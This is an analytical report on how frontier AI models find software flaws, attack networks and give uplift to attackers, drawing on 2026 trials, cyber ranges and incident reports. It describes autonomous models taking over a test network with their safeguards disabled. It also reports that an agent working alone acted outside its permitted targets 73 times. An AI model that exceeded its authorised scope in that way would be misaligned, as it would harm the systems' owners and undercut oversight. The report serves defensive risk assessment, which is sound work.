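The rise from 22 to 271 may partly reflect differences in how long the two searches ran and how much of the browser they covered, as well as improvement from one model to the next. To compare the models, Mozilla would have had to run both on the same code with the same budget. Mozilla gave most of the 271 flaws no separate entry (CVE) in the public register of vulnerabilities, so outsiders cannot easily check how serious each one was.

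The result was very different for curl, a program for transferring data over the internet that has more than twenty billion installations in phones, cars and other devices. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, wrote in his blog post *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026) that he received a Mythos report on 6 May listing five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of checking, curl's security team accepted one as a low-severity vulnerability. Three were false positives because they concerned behaviour that curl's documentation already described, and the team classed the fifth as an ordinary bug. The report also described about twenty bugs that were not vulnerabilities, with hardly any false positives among them.

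By then, curl had been through far more AI checking than Mozilla's code. Over the previous eight to ten months, other AI tools had led to 200 to 300 fixes in curl, or more than one for every thousand lines of code. Probably a dozen or more of these fixed confirmed vulnerabilities. Mozilla had been using frontier models for only about two months.

The same model can find far fewer flaws in a program that has already been checked. Suppose a program contains 20 flaws that AI tools could find, and a new model finds 80% of those that remain. It would find 16 if nobody had searched before, but only one or two if earlier tools had already removed 18. The real drop would probably be steeper, because flaws that survive several searches tend to be harder to find.

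Firefox has many millions of lines of code, so its size could also explain a good part of the gap. The model found one vulnerability in the 178,000 lines of curl it analysed, and at that rate a program would need about 48 million lines to produce 271. But a single finding is a poor basis for a rate. The true rate could be more than five times as high, in which case about 9 million lines would be enough.

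Stenberg concluded that the "big hype" around Mythos was "primarily marketing", since he saw no sign that it found flaws better than earlier tools had. This is a reasonable view of its results on curl. But code that several good tools have already searched is a poor test of whether a new model is better, because even a much better one would have little left to find. Stenberg acknowledged that curl was only one project, and he expected that any project that had not yet used AI tools would probably find a "huge number" of flaws. A firm with unsearched code should therefore expect a result closer to Mozilla's than to curl's.

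### More flaws found and more money spent

Epoch AI's June analysis found a clear jump in models' ability to write exploits, but not in their ability to find flaws. Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend in writing exploits. Epoch AI attributes much of that lead to four sets of tests, including AISI's cyber ranges and SCONE-Bench, in which models attack financial contracts on the Ethereum blockchain. GPT-5.5 had a smaller lead, with a 90% interval of one to five months.

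No comparable test existed for finding flaws, because the best models already scored close to the maximum on the available ones. Epoch AI therefore counted the high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities recorded at 21 organisations. The count was 142% above its 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. Some flaws enter the public record late, so the May figure was likely to rise.

Spending on the search rose at the same time. Anthropic had promised up to $100 million in model credits, and OpenAI had its own programme for defenders. In May the count of flaws was about 3.6 times its earlier level. If spending had doubled, that would mean 1.8 times as many flaws found per dollar, but if it had risen sixfold, it would mean 40% fewer. Unless we know how much spending rose, the higher count does not show how much better the model was.

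The same problem affects the partners' own accounts. Anthropic said in May that partners had found thousands of high- and critical-severity flaws with Mythos Preview, according to dig.watch's *Anthropic says AI system identified thousands of critical software flaws*. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, said that frontier models had done a year's worth of penetration testing (authorised attempts to break in) in under three weeks. That statement also covered OpenAI's models, so it supports using AI for penetration testing more than using Mythos in particular.

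The sceptics pointed out that GPT-5.5 had matched Mythos Preview on many tests and had launched without causing a catastrophe. They could also cite curl and Aisle's results with small open models. Epoch AI answered that the comparisons with GPT-5.5 on exploits were often flawed, as described earlier, but it largely agreed that earlier models were already very good at finding vulnerabilities.

Epoch AI thought the model's practical advantage in finding flaws lay in raising fewer false alarms and judging severity better. A model that can write a working exploit can check whether a suspected flaw is real. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, also reported few false positives. The curl results are mixed on this point, since the security team rejected most of the supposed vulnerabilities but few of the ordinary bugs. (Epoch AI counts four false positives for curl because it includes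 the ordinary bug.)

If much of the spring's increase came from more searching, a firm choosing a tool has a reason to start with a model it can already buy, because it can get much of the benefit without waiting for access to a restricted model.

### AISI's search of its own cloud

AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a two-week exercise in which it tried several frontier models, using three methods, on a staging copy of its own research platform, which runs on Amazon's cloud. The copy had the same settings and defences as the live platform but no real data. The imagined attacker already had an ordinary researcher's access and wanted to reach other people's data or steal login credentials.

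| Method | How staff used the model | What they got |
|---|---|---|
| Source code analysis | Gave a coding agent the code and asked for a security review | The most reports of "high" or "critical" flaws, many of them overstated |
| Automated probing | Built an agent that tried to get from a researcher's account to restricted data | A working route to other users' data |
| Joint testing | A security researcher directed the model and approved each action | The same underlying weakness |

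The route to other users' data had five steps and required no mistake by the victim. AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it. One model found it for under £150 in tokens, and tokens for the whole project cost less than £1,000.

These prices do not include staff time. Source code analysis was the easiest method to start but took the most staff time overall, because only experienced engineers who knew the platform could tell which reports mattered. Some reported flaws were deliberate design choices, and others were already blocked by other parts of the system. The two methods that took more work to set up gave clearer results, because an agent that reached the restricted data had shown that the flaw was real.

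The exercise also tested AISI's alerting systems, which its early cyber ranges could not do. A basic commercial system flagged none of the agent's activity as a security event. A more advanced one detected repeated attempts to use other credentials and some unexpected network traffic. AISI does not report whether those alerts would have let staff stop the five-step attack in time. Even so, any organisation that relies on a basic system has good reason to test it.

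### The UK government's pilots

The Government Cyber Coordination Centre, a partnership between the NCSC and the technology department, ran a larger search. For a month, teams from nine government organisations met weekly to scan code that the government had already published. The centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab* reports 407 findings for £13,000 in tokens, or about £32 each. Departments already knew about some of these flaws and had guarded against them in other ways. The teams fixed all the critical ones and found no evidence that anyone had exploited any of the 407.

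One critical flaw affected the code behind an important digital service. If an outsider posted a specially written comment on a proposed change, the system that automatically processes such changes would run part of the comment as a command. An attacker could have used this to steal secret keys and tamper with the code.

The teams got their best results by giving models narrow tasks within a fixed sequence. One team used six stages, each challenging the findings of the one before, and then a person checked every line. Another ran conventional scanners first and had a model investigate what they flagged. The centre concluded that how a team organised the work mattered more than which of the leading models it used.

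On 12 October, AI minister Kanishka Narayan told Parliament that two pilots had used AI to "find and address 1,352 vulnerabilities" in 548 code repositories across 18 departments (Narayan, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026). That is about 2.5 per repository. A Cabinet Office press release issued the same day, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), links the pilots to the coordination centre's study. The 407 findings are therefore probably part of the 1,352, and adding the two figures would count them twice.

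The programme is known as Project Dromos. Chapman (2026), in *AI uncovers 1,300 flaws in UK government cyber defences*, reports that the government has not published a breakdown by severity or department. The government says it has fixed all the critical flaws, but without a breakdown readers can't tell how many there were. Narayan called the findings "vulnerabilities", while the press release at one point called them "potential cyber vulnerabilities", which could include reports that nobody had confirmed. The word "address" is also vague, since a department can address a flaw by repairing it or by deciding that another control makes it harmless.

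The government has put £24 million into extending the programme. The pilots support an extension because they found critical flaws at a low token cost, and the next phase will cover private code that they did not search. They are weaker evidence for spending this much, which is more than 1,800 times the token bill for the nine-organisation study. The value of the spending will depend on how many serious flaws remain and how quickly departments can repair them, neither of which can be worked out from the published total.

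Outsiders were still finding problems a month after Narayan's statement. Lojo (2026) reported in *Researcher Finds 100-Plus Flaws in UK Government Code* that a researcher had found more than 100 serious flaws in government code. Two days later, Kobie (2026) reported in *Researchers ‘god-tier’ flaws and leaked credentials in UK government’s open source codebases* that the security company ControlPlane had found leaked credentials and other weaknesses. Either the pilots missed many problems in these repositories or they had not searched them, in which case the new findings mainly show how much code was still unsearched.

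Two independent searches of the same code can give a rough estimate of how many flaws both missed. If the first finds n₁ flaws, the second finds n₂, and m appear in both, the estimated total is n₁ × n₂ ÷ m. Suppose one team finds 40 flaws, another finds 30, and 20 of those flaws are on both lists. The estimated total is 60, and the teams found 50 between them, so about ten remain undiscovered. The true total is usually higher, because both teams tend to find the same easy flaws. Departments could still learn more from the overlap than from a single total.

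### What an organisation learns from its own test

An organisation cannot tell from a published score whether an attack would work on its own systems. AISI knew the route through its platform worked because an agent had followed it. A bank can use the same kind of test to learn whether its monitoring detects an intruder moving between accounts, then repeat the attack after a repair to check that the repair works.

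These results apply only to the starting point and systems tested. AISI's agent began with a researcher's access, so the exercise did not measure how easily an outsider could get in. The government teams searched code, which would not necessarily reveal a weak password or a badly configured server. A search that finds little also does not guarantee that the software is safe. While Stenberg drafted his post about the single curl vulnerability, other researchers sent in new reports of suspected problems.

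Skilled staff are harder to obtain than tokens. AISI has its own cyber specialists and built its agent with its own testing software, and the coordination centre worked with experts from AISI and the NCSC. To get the same results from the same models, a small council or manufacturer would have to hire someone to set up the search and judge the findings.

Checking false positives can take up most of that person's time. Suppose a scan produces 200 reports, each takes three hours to check, and one in five is real, as with curl's supposed vulnerabilities. The firm spends 600 hours confirming 40 flaws, or 15 hours per flaw. If an automatic filter removes half of the false reports and none of the real ones, the work falls to 360 hours, or nine per flaw. Real filters will sometimes discard a real flaw, so staff should check a sample of what the filter rejects.

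Access to the best model matters less, because every model AISI tried on its platform found something worth fixing, and leading open models trail closed ones by only a few months on AISI's cyber tests. Stenberg signed a contract to use Mythos Preview, but after waiting for weeks he accepted someone else's offer to run it for him. A firm can run an open model on its own machines, which avoids sending private code to an outside company. The government teams started with published code partly because they could share it with model providers after little extra review.

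### When findings outrun repairs

In the government study, agents suggested possible flaws far faster than staff could check them, and the Government Cyber Coordination Centre noted that findings still had to go through the usual patching process. The gap between finding and fixing flaws can be wider when the searcher does not own the software. For example, if a company reports 5,000 flaws to the maintainers of open-source projects and its records show repairs for 200, only 4% of the flaws have a recorded fix.

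The real share of fixed flaws could be higher, since some reports might be recent and a maintainer might fix a flaw before anyone updates the records. Some reports could also be wrong, as three of the five reports about curl were. But even if maintainers had fixed five times as many flaws as the records showed, four in five would still be open.

Mozilla repaired 271 flaws in one release because it had a team working on its own product. But many open-source projects depend on a few volunteers, so an organisation that scans their software can find a serious flaw and still have to wait for someone else to fix it. In the meantime, the organisation may have to switch off the affected feature or restrict access to it.

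A backlog can take a long time to clear even when new findings stop. A department with 400 confirmed flaws that repairs 20 a month needs 20 months to fix them all. If scans add 30 a month, it never catches up. Searching less would make the list shorter, but the flaws would still be there for attackers to find. Determining whether attackers are exploiting more of them requires evidence from real incidents.

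The department therefore has to choose what to repair first, and it should not simply accept the model's severity ratings, which AISI's engineers often found too high. Low ratings can also mislead. Palo Alto Networks and Cloudflare both reported that Mythos Preview could combine minor flaws into a serious attack. Such a chain can also make repair easier. The attack on AISI's platform needed all five steps, so removing any one would have blocked that route. A team that cannot fix everything can start with the easiest step to remove from each serious chain, provided it then runs the attack again to check that the model does not find another route.

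## From test scores to what attackers gain

A department with many unfixed security flaws needs to know how much AI helps the people who might exploit them. A model's score on a cyber range is only part of the answer, because uplift also depends on what the same attackers can do without the model.

### Trials with people

Researchers can measure uplift directly. They recruit people of known skill, give the model to a random half, and set everyone the same attacks with the same time limit. The uplift is the completion rate with the model minus the rate without it.

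Unless participants are randomly assigned to use AI, those who choose it may differ from the rest in other ways. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* describes NeuroGrid, a 72-hour contest in which about 73% of 120 AI-assisted teams solved at least one challenge, compared with 46% of 958 human-only teams. But the teams had registered for one category or the other. If many of the human-only teams were beginners who tried one challenge and left, part of the 27-point gap is not due to AI.

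Randomised trials can also mislead. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting AI tests in chemistry and biology, warns that people in the group without AI may use it after hours or come across AI-written answers in search results, which would make the uplift look smaller than it is. Paid volunteers may give up sooner than a determined attacker would, and a small trial may miss a difference that matters.

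*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of a cyber trial that AISI commissioned from RAND, a US research institute. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 participants attempted three complete attacks. Half of them could use models such as GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Nearly everyone failed the harder attacks, with or without AI. On the easiest attack, the completion rate with AI was 18 percentage points higher among novices and 5 points higher among people with technical skills. Most of the differences in completion rates were not statistically significant.

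A statistically insignificant result does not show that there was no uplift. Suppose 48% of 40 novices with an AI model completed an attack, compared with 30% of 40 novices without one. The gap is 18 points, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about −3 to 39 points. A minister could not rule out that the model was useless to novices, or that it more than doubled their success rate.

The novices gained most on the first questions of each attack. Aguirre and colleagues think AI gave them basic skills, the motivation to continue, or both. This suggests a larger number of attacks (N in the earlier formula for a firm's added loss) more than a higher chance that each one succeeds. Half of the people with AI access met refusals, and 40% of those had to follow up at least three times. The trial therefore included some of the obstacles an ordinary customer would face, which AISI removes when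 it tests models with safeguards disabled.

### How quickly the RAND result aged

RAND later gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running on the newer models Claude Sonnet and Opus 4.6. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agent solved each challenge in under an hour, at a total cost of less than $20, using prompts that contained no meaningful knowledge of hacking. The people in the trial had worked for up to eight hours with models that could only chat.

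This second test had no control group, but the trial provides a rough one. If almost nobody can complete the harder attacks unaided, and anybody who can install Claude Code can complete them, the uplift on those attacks is close to 100 percentage points. That estimate assumes novices would do as well as RAND's researchers, who stepped in when a process hung. Also, nobody was defending the targets, and one model saved time and money by using progress that another had already made on a target.

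Even with these caveats, the trial's result was out of date when RAND published it in May, because the trial used chatbots from the previous summer and the second test used models available in April. A ministry that cited the trial as evidence of low uplift would have been relying on results from the older chatbots.

### What a recent agent adds to a skilled tester

In November, *Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reported a trial in which people worked with an agent of this newer kind. The researchers recruited 40 people, paired them mainly by penetration testing experience, and let one member of each pair use Claude Code running on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Everyone had eight hours to attack a copy of the same network from outside. Experts scored each confirmed finding from 1 point for minor information to 8 for complete control of a machine or its main function. The researchers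 also ran the agent once without a person directing it.

| Measure | 20 people with the model | 20 people without it | Model alone, one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 65.95 | 26.75 | 76 |
| Average number of findings | 15.3 | 5.6 | 22 |
| Had findings on the internal network | 13 people | 3 people | No |
| Acted outside the permitted targets | 15 people | 2 people | Yes, 73 times |

The person with the model scored higher in 18 of the 20 pairs. All 40 people got into the internet-facing part of the network, but 65% of those with the model went on to find weaknesses in the internal network, compared with 15% of those without it. Ignoring the pairing, a gap that large would arise by chance only about three times in a thousand. However, someone working without AI got the highest individual score, 158.

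Yu and colleagues conclude that people and models together can get further into a network than either alone. The evidence that people with the model beat people without it is good. The comparison with the model alone is much weaker because it rests on a single run. If the agent could reach the internal network in 65% of attempts, a single run would still fail about a third of the time.

People with the model made 505 attempts on forbidden targets and those without it made 8, though four people accounted for 87% of the 505. A company that hires penetration testers should therefore block their access to forbidden systems, as well as listing those systems in the contract.

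Neither trial settles whether novices or experts gain more. Aguirre and colleagues saw signs of a larger gain for novices, while *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) found that experts wrote better prompts and that novices' poor prompts led to failures. Prompting skill may matter less with agents, since Claude Code solved RAND's challenges from very simple instructions.

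Both trials compared people using AI with people using none, but working without AI is becoming unusual. Yu and colleagues surveyed 167 people with penetration-testing experience, and 95% had used language models for such work in the past year. A laboratory deciding whether to release a new model needs to know how much more attackers could do with it than with the models they already have, so it should give the control group the best of those existing models.

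### A biology trial and its limits as a guide

A biology study shows that a model can score well on tests while its users gain little. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) notes that frontier models had outperformed experts on tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting. It then describes a trial in which 153 novices spent eight weeks in a real laboratory, one group with only the internet and the other with frontier models as well. Three core tasks represented the main steps in producing a virus. All three were completed by 4 of the 77 people with models (5.2%) and 5 of the 76 without (6.6%).

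The trial recorded only nine successes on the core sequence, so the ratio of the two success rates could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.25 to 2.6. When Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks, they estimated that a model would make success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. A small benefit is therefore more likely than none, but the trial gives no sign of the large benefit that the models' test scores might have suggested.

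The novices had trouble getting accurate answers from the models, which often suggested the wrong materials for one of the tasks. They also had to learn to handle cells and equipment. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

Cyberattacks don't require this kind of manual skill, so a better comparison may be *LLM novice uplift on dual use in silico biology tasks* (2026), which tested people on biology tasks done on a computer. Novices with models were about four times as accurate as novices without them, and models alone often did better than novices using them. If the same is true of cyberattacks, a novice gains most by letting the model work alone.

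The lack of manual work cannot be the whole explanation, because RAND's cyber trial took place on computers and still found little uplift. Both low-uplift trials used 2025 models and relied on people to ask for help and carry out the answers themselves. An agent can type the command, read the error message and try again itself. The biology result is therefore a good reason to doubt that test scores translate directly into uplift, but it is weak evidence that a cyber agent in December 2026 would provide little uplift.

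### From a benchmark to an estimated loss

Trials do not measure how many people will attack or how much damage they will do. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, try to estimate both. They object to the way laboratories tie safeguards to capability thresholds, because a laboratory that has not measured risk cannot tell how much its safeguards reduce it. Their method has six steps:

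1. Choose attack scenarios. With the help of four security experts, the researchers settled on nine, including ransomware and the disruption of infrastructure.
2. Break each scenario into four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success. The chance of success depends on a series of steps taken from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods.
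3. Estimate each factor for attackers who make little or no use of AI, from past cases and threat reports.
4. Choose test results as indicators. The paper uses Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag tasks, and BountyBench, which is based on flaws in real software.
5. Ask experts how each factor would change if a model could solve tasks of a given difficulty.
6. Draw a value for each factor at random from the experts' ranges, work out the yearly loss, and repeat this many times. The result is a range of losses and not a single figure.

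Suppose, using invented numbers, that a ransomware attack has four steps, and that without AI the chances of completing them are 50%, 50%, 40% and 50%. Multiplied together, these give the whole attack a 5% chance of success. If AI raises the chance of completing the first step to 60%, the attack's chance of success rises to 6%.

| Factor | Without AI | With AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of criminal groups | 100 | 120 | × 1.2 |
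| Attempts per group in a year | 20 | 25 | × 1.25 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 5% | 6% | × 1.2 |
| Damage from a success | £1 million | £1.1 million | × 1.1 |
| Expected yearly loss | £100 million | £198 million | × 1.98 |

The loss almost doubles even though no factor rises by more than a quarter. Murray and colleagues similarly found that, across their scenarios, all four factors contributed to the increase and none dominated. A capability test is most informative about the chance of success, so it could miss most of the added loss.

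Errors multiply as well. Suppose the baseline is known exactly, but each figure in the "With AI" column could be too high or too low by a factor of 1.5. If the four errors are independent, the loss could be off by a factor of 1.5², or 2.25, in either direction. The exponent is the square root of the number of factors, because independent errors partly cancel out. This gives a range from £88 million to £446 million, which includes the £100 million baseline. If the same expert is too pessimistic about everything, the errors do not cancel out and the range is wider still.

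The most important judgement comes in the fifth step. No dataset shows how many more criminals take up ransomware when a model solves a harder Cybench task, so experts have to guess. Nine experts did this for one scenario, in two rounds with a discussion in between (a Delphi study). They disagreed most about the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage, and they disagreed more when the task was harder. To produce many estimates, the researchers prompted language models to act as experts, and one human expert checked the results for implausible values. The models' estimates of uplift were often lower than the human experts' and were stated with more certainty.

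In seven of the nine scenarios, the estimated risk was higher with the AI of the time than without it. These estimates summarize what real and simulated experts believed, so they should not count as further evidence of uplift alongside the trials. The method also can't distinguish between models that saturate its benchmarks, because a better model gets the same estimated loss.

Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions at this stage, but a firm can still use their structure and fill in the four factors for itself. A hospital group that did this might find that it has good evidence about its chance of stopping an attack but has never worked out what a week without its records would cost.

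### A network of probabilities

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) also proposes replacing thresholds based on capability alone. It shows that the laboratories' current wording is vague. Microsoft's policy refers to "meaningful uplift" and Google's to "sufficient uplift", without specifying how much is enough. The start-up Magic is more specific. One of its conditions is that the model makes it at least ten times cheaper for an expert attacker to find unknown flaws or break critical infrastructure.

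They propose a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked events in which each event's probability depends on the events that lead to it. A network for phishing might link the quality of an AI-written email to the chance that somebody clicks, and that chance to the resulting loss. When new evidence arrives, the analyst updates the probabilities with Bayes' rule.

Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 30% chance that a model makes phishing much more effective (all numbers here are invented). A trial then finds that staff click more often on the model's emails. The analyst judges that this result had an 80% chance if the model is much more effective and a 20% chance if it is not. The new probability is (0.3 × 0.8) ÷ (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2), or 63%. An analyst who trusted the trial less and used 60% and 40% instead would get 39%. The same trial could therefore justify action in one ministry and not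 in another.

Murray and colleagues also represent their scenarios as Bayesian networks, so the two papers differ more in purpose than in mathematics. Murray and colleagues estimate yearly losses from benchmark scores. Jackson and colleagues aim to combine many kinds of evidence to decide when a risk becomes intolerable, and they apply the method to phishing, which tests of hacking skill hardly cover. Analysts using their method must still decide which events to include, how strongly to link them and where to set the limit. Jackson and colleagues propose no single definitive threshold, and no calculation could provide one, because how much risk a society should accept is a political question.

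### The attack record in 2026

Criminals and states were using AI in cyberattacks well before the tests of 2026. Jackson and colleagues describe two cases that Anthropic investigated in 2025. In one, a criminal with limited skills used a coding agent to steal data from 17 organisations in a month and demand ransoms of up to $500,000. In the other, a Chinese state-sponsored group used AI to carry out 80–90% of the tactical work in a spying campaign. These cases show that AI could help real attackers, but they don't show how often it did.

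In September 2026, Martin (2026) wrote in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers had issued patches at record rates since June, but attacks overall had not risen comparably. On 3 November, the NCSC's head, Richard Horne, warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents in the coming months. Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months* that experts had still not seen exploitation increase in line with the number of flaws.

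Three weeks later, the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, reports that attackers were using agent software built for authorised security testing, with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. The software worked faster and searched more thoroughly than attackers without it. But none of the weaknesses it exploited were new, a point the NCSC also makes in the title of its own post, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*. Best practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks.

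The two November statements are compatible. AI-assisted attacks can become more common while the total changes little, if criminals use agents for attacks they would previously have carried out by hand. Attackers can also exploit old flaws more often while ignoring most of the new ones defenders have found.

Counts of flaws are a poor substitute for counts of attacks. If the number of flaws recorded in a year doubles from 50,000 to 100,000, and attackers exploit 1% of them in both years, the number of exploited flaws also doubles, from 500 to 1,000. But the number of attacks might not double, because some flaws expose only one firm while a flaw in a popular product can expose thousands.

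For a firm, the NCSC's report is mainly evidence about N, the number of serious attacks it faces in a year. Martin's account gives no figures for the rise, so a board can't tell how much to raise its old estimate, but it can double N in the calculation and see whether any decision changes. Current tools are also noisy and easy to detect, which a firm can use to its advantage if it watches its networks. The NCSC warns that future tools may be stealthier.

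### Why harm lags behind capability

The rise that the NCSC reported began about five months after the April models that solved RAND's challenges. Some delay is expected, because most criminals use tools built by others and need access to a cheap enough model. AISI had found that open models trailed closed ones by four to seven months on cyber tasks. Adding that lag to April gives August to November, which fits the timing of the rise. But the attacks exploited such basic weaknesses that older models might have been enough, so the match could be a coincidence.

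Victims also take time to discover and report a break-in, and growth from a small base is hard to see in the total number of attacks. Suppose that AI-assisted attacks start at 1 in every 100 and double every two months while other attacks stay constant. After six months, AI-assisted attacks have increased eightfold, but the total has risen by only 7%, which could easily be mistaken for ordinary variation. After a year, the total has risen by 63%.

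The lack of a rise in September was therefore weak evidence that the spring test results had been exaggerated. The rise reported in November does not prove that the tests predicted it, because AISI had tested whether models could complete long attacks on a network, while the NCSC described agents finding forgotten keys and unprotected connections between programs.

Defenders may take longer than attackers to put AI agents to use. Dave Chismon, an NCSC technology chief, argues that an attacking agent can easily tell whether an exploit has worked, while a defending agent has no such clear signal and can take down a live system by mistake. In its annual review, the NCSC still expects defenders to keep a structural advantage, because they control their own networks and can change them. That advantage requires investment, and Chismon advises organisations to improve their security in the usual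 ways without waiting for automated defences.

### Which attacks count as AI attacks

Investigators often cannot tell whether an attacker used AI. A server's logs may record that an intruder logged in with a stolen password, but not whether a person or an agent entered it. A developer can inspect suspicious activity on its own service, as Anthropic did in 2025, but it has no records from an open model running on a criminal's own machine. The evidence also over-represents noisy tools, which investigators are more likely to detect and recognise. Sperisen and colleagues add that agents can build on earlier break-ins, which makes it harder to work out who did what.

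Even when investigators are sure that an attacker used AI, they do not know what would have happened without it, so a count of AI-assisted incidents does not show how many incidents AI caused. Suppose a country has 100 serious incidents in spring, none involving AI, and 120 in autumn, 40 of them AI-assisted. AI may have caused 20 of the autumn incidents, if there would otherwise have been 100 again. It may have caused none, if all 40 attackers would have succeeded anyway and something else explains the rise. Or it may have caused all 40, if the total would otherwise have fallen to 80.

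A ministry considering restrictions on open models needs to resolve this, because the benefit of restrictions depends on how many attacks they would prevent. A firm can remove a forgotten key without resolving it, since a human intruder could use the key too. Aguirre and colleagues recommend a widely accessible database of correlations between AI misuse and malicious cyber activity. The database would be more useful to such a ministry if each entry also recorded how investigators identified the AI and which steps of the attack the AI carried out.

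## The Zero Energy test and the advice that followed

Incident records lag months behind new models, so organisations still depend on tests for early warning. On 1 December 2026, AISI published results from Zero Energy, its hardest cyber range so far. Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, solved it in every run they completed. The NCSC responded the same day by telling organisations that a risk analysis from 2025 or earlier was probably out of date.

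### A network with no planted route

Zero Energy simulates the IT network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it. Zorz reports that SpecterOps, a US security company, helped to build the range and that the NCSC helped to review its security design. Unlike The Last Ones, the range has no planted attack route, so any route a model found was one the builders had not intended.

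The network has three separate installations of Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing a company's accounts and machines. They serve the corporate, management and research parts of the company, so an intruder who takes over one does not automatically control the others. Administrators have a dedicated workstation for their most sensitive work. Machines run protective software and sign or encrypt the traffic between them.

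Each model started on a machine running Kali Linux, a version of Linux that comes with hacking tools. The machine could reach the network, but the model had no login details. AISI gave the model no guidance beyond its goal, which was to gain control of the research systems by recovering the password hash of their main administrator account. A hash is the scrambled form in which Windows stores a password, and an intruder who has it can often log in without the password.

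| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

An infrastructure fault unrelated to the model ended GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run early, so AISI was right to leave that run out. Counting it as a failure would only change the 95% interval for the model's true success rate from 74–100% to 65–99%. For GPT-6.2 Astra, the interval is 76–100%. About ten runs were too few to conclude much in April, but here even the lowest of these bounds, 65%, means that most attempts succeed.

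AISI acknowledges that GPT-5.6 Sol might have solved the range with more time, more tokens or different prompts. But OpenAI released Sol in July and began releasing GPT-6 Astra in early September, so its models went from never solving the range to solving it every time in about two months. AISI has not yet tested other laboratories' models on the range, though it expects to. The result is no reason to think that OpenAI's models are more dangerous than Anthropic's or Google's.

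GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens, fewer than the 100 million that AISI allowed for each attempt at The Last Ones. Because every run succeeded, an attacker would not have to pay for failed attempts, and $168 is close to the full price of a takeover. That would buy about 50 minutes of an expert's time at $200 an hour. Both Astra models solved every run, so their results differ only in speed and cost.

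AISI was also struck that the models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, drawing on cryptography and knowledge of how operating systems work internally. It had not seen this in its ranges before, perhaps partly because those earlier ranges had a planted route, which gave models less need to invent anything.

### Which way each limit points

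AISI describes its findings as "a floor, not a ceiling", according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). A better scaffold, a larger budget or a person steering the model could produce stronger attacks. That claim is about the models' ability. They could still do worse against a real company, because several features of the test made the attack easier than it would be on a well-run network.

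AISI disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so the result overstates what an ordinary customer can do. It is a better guide to what somebody could do after getting past the safeguards, or with an equally capable open model. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI ran the GPT-6.2 Astra tests between 10 and 13 November, on a version that OpenAI had not yet released. OpenAI told The Guardian that it then launched the model with tighter safeguards and extra vetting for people who want broader access.

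Zero Energy had automatic protection on its machines, but no person or AI system responded to alarms, so the test also overstates the danger to a firm with a good security team. Irregular's September tests suggest that stealth is improving more slowly than other attack skills. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on individual tasks in finding and exploiting flaws, compared with 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but on evasion it scored 52%, compared with 51% for Sol.

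Some real organisations, however, are not much better at noticing an intruder than Zero Energy was. CISA, the US cyber agency, runs red teams, which attack an organisation with its permission to test its defences. The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026) reports that these teams gained control of the whole Windows domain at two organisations, and that only one organisation's security team detected and contained the initial intrusion. CISA (2023) describes an earlier exercise in which an organisation with mature security never noticed the red team, even when the team tried to trigger a response. Three organisations are too few to estimate a detection rate, and an AI agent may be easier to detect than a skilled human team. But a firm should not assume that this limit applies to it just because it has a security team.

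The time an attack takes also matters. If GPT-6.2 Astra started at 6 pm, its median run would finish at about 9.20 the next morning, and its fastest, which took 5 hours 18 minutes, would finish before midnight. A firm with nobody on duty at night would probably find out too late in either case.

AISI turned off virtualization-based security, a group of Windows protections, because it worked poorly with the nested virtual machines the range ran on. One of these protections, Credential Guard, stops an intruder who controls a machine from simply reading the login secrets in its memory. Turning it off made the range easier, but it is unclear by how much. Credential Guard does not protect the password database on the server that checks logins, which held the hash the models had to recover. It might have slowed the models down without blocking the last step.

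**Older patches.** The systems' latest security updates dated from before September 2026. This made the range easier if the models used flaws that software makers have since fixed, but made no difference if they used flaws that nobody had fixed. A firm that patches within days therefore has reason for some caution about the result. Many firms are further behind on patching than Zero Energy was, and for them the range was, if anything, too well patched to be representative.

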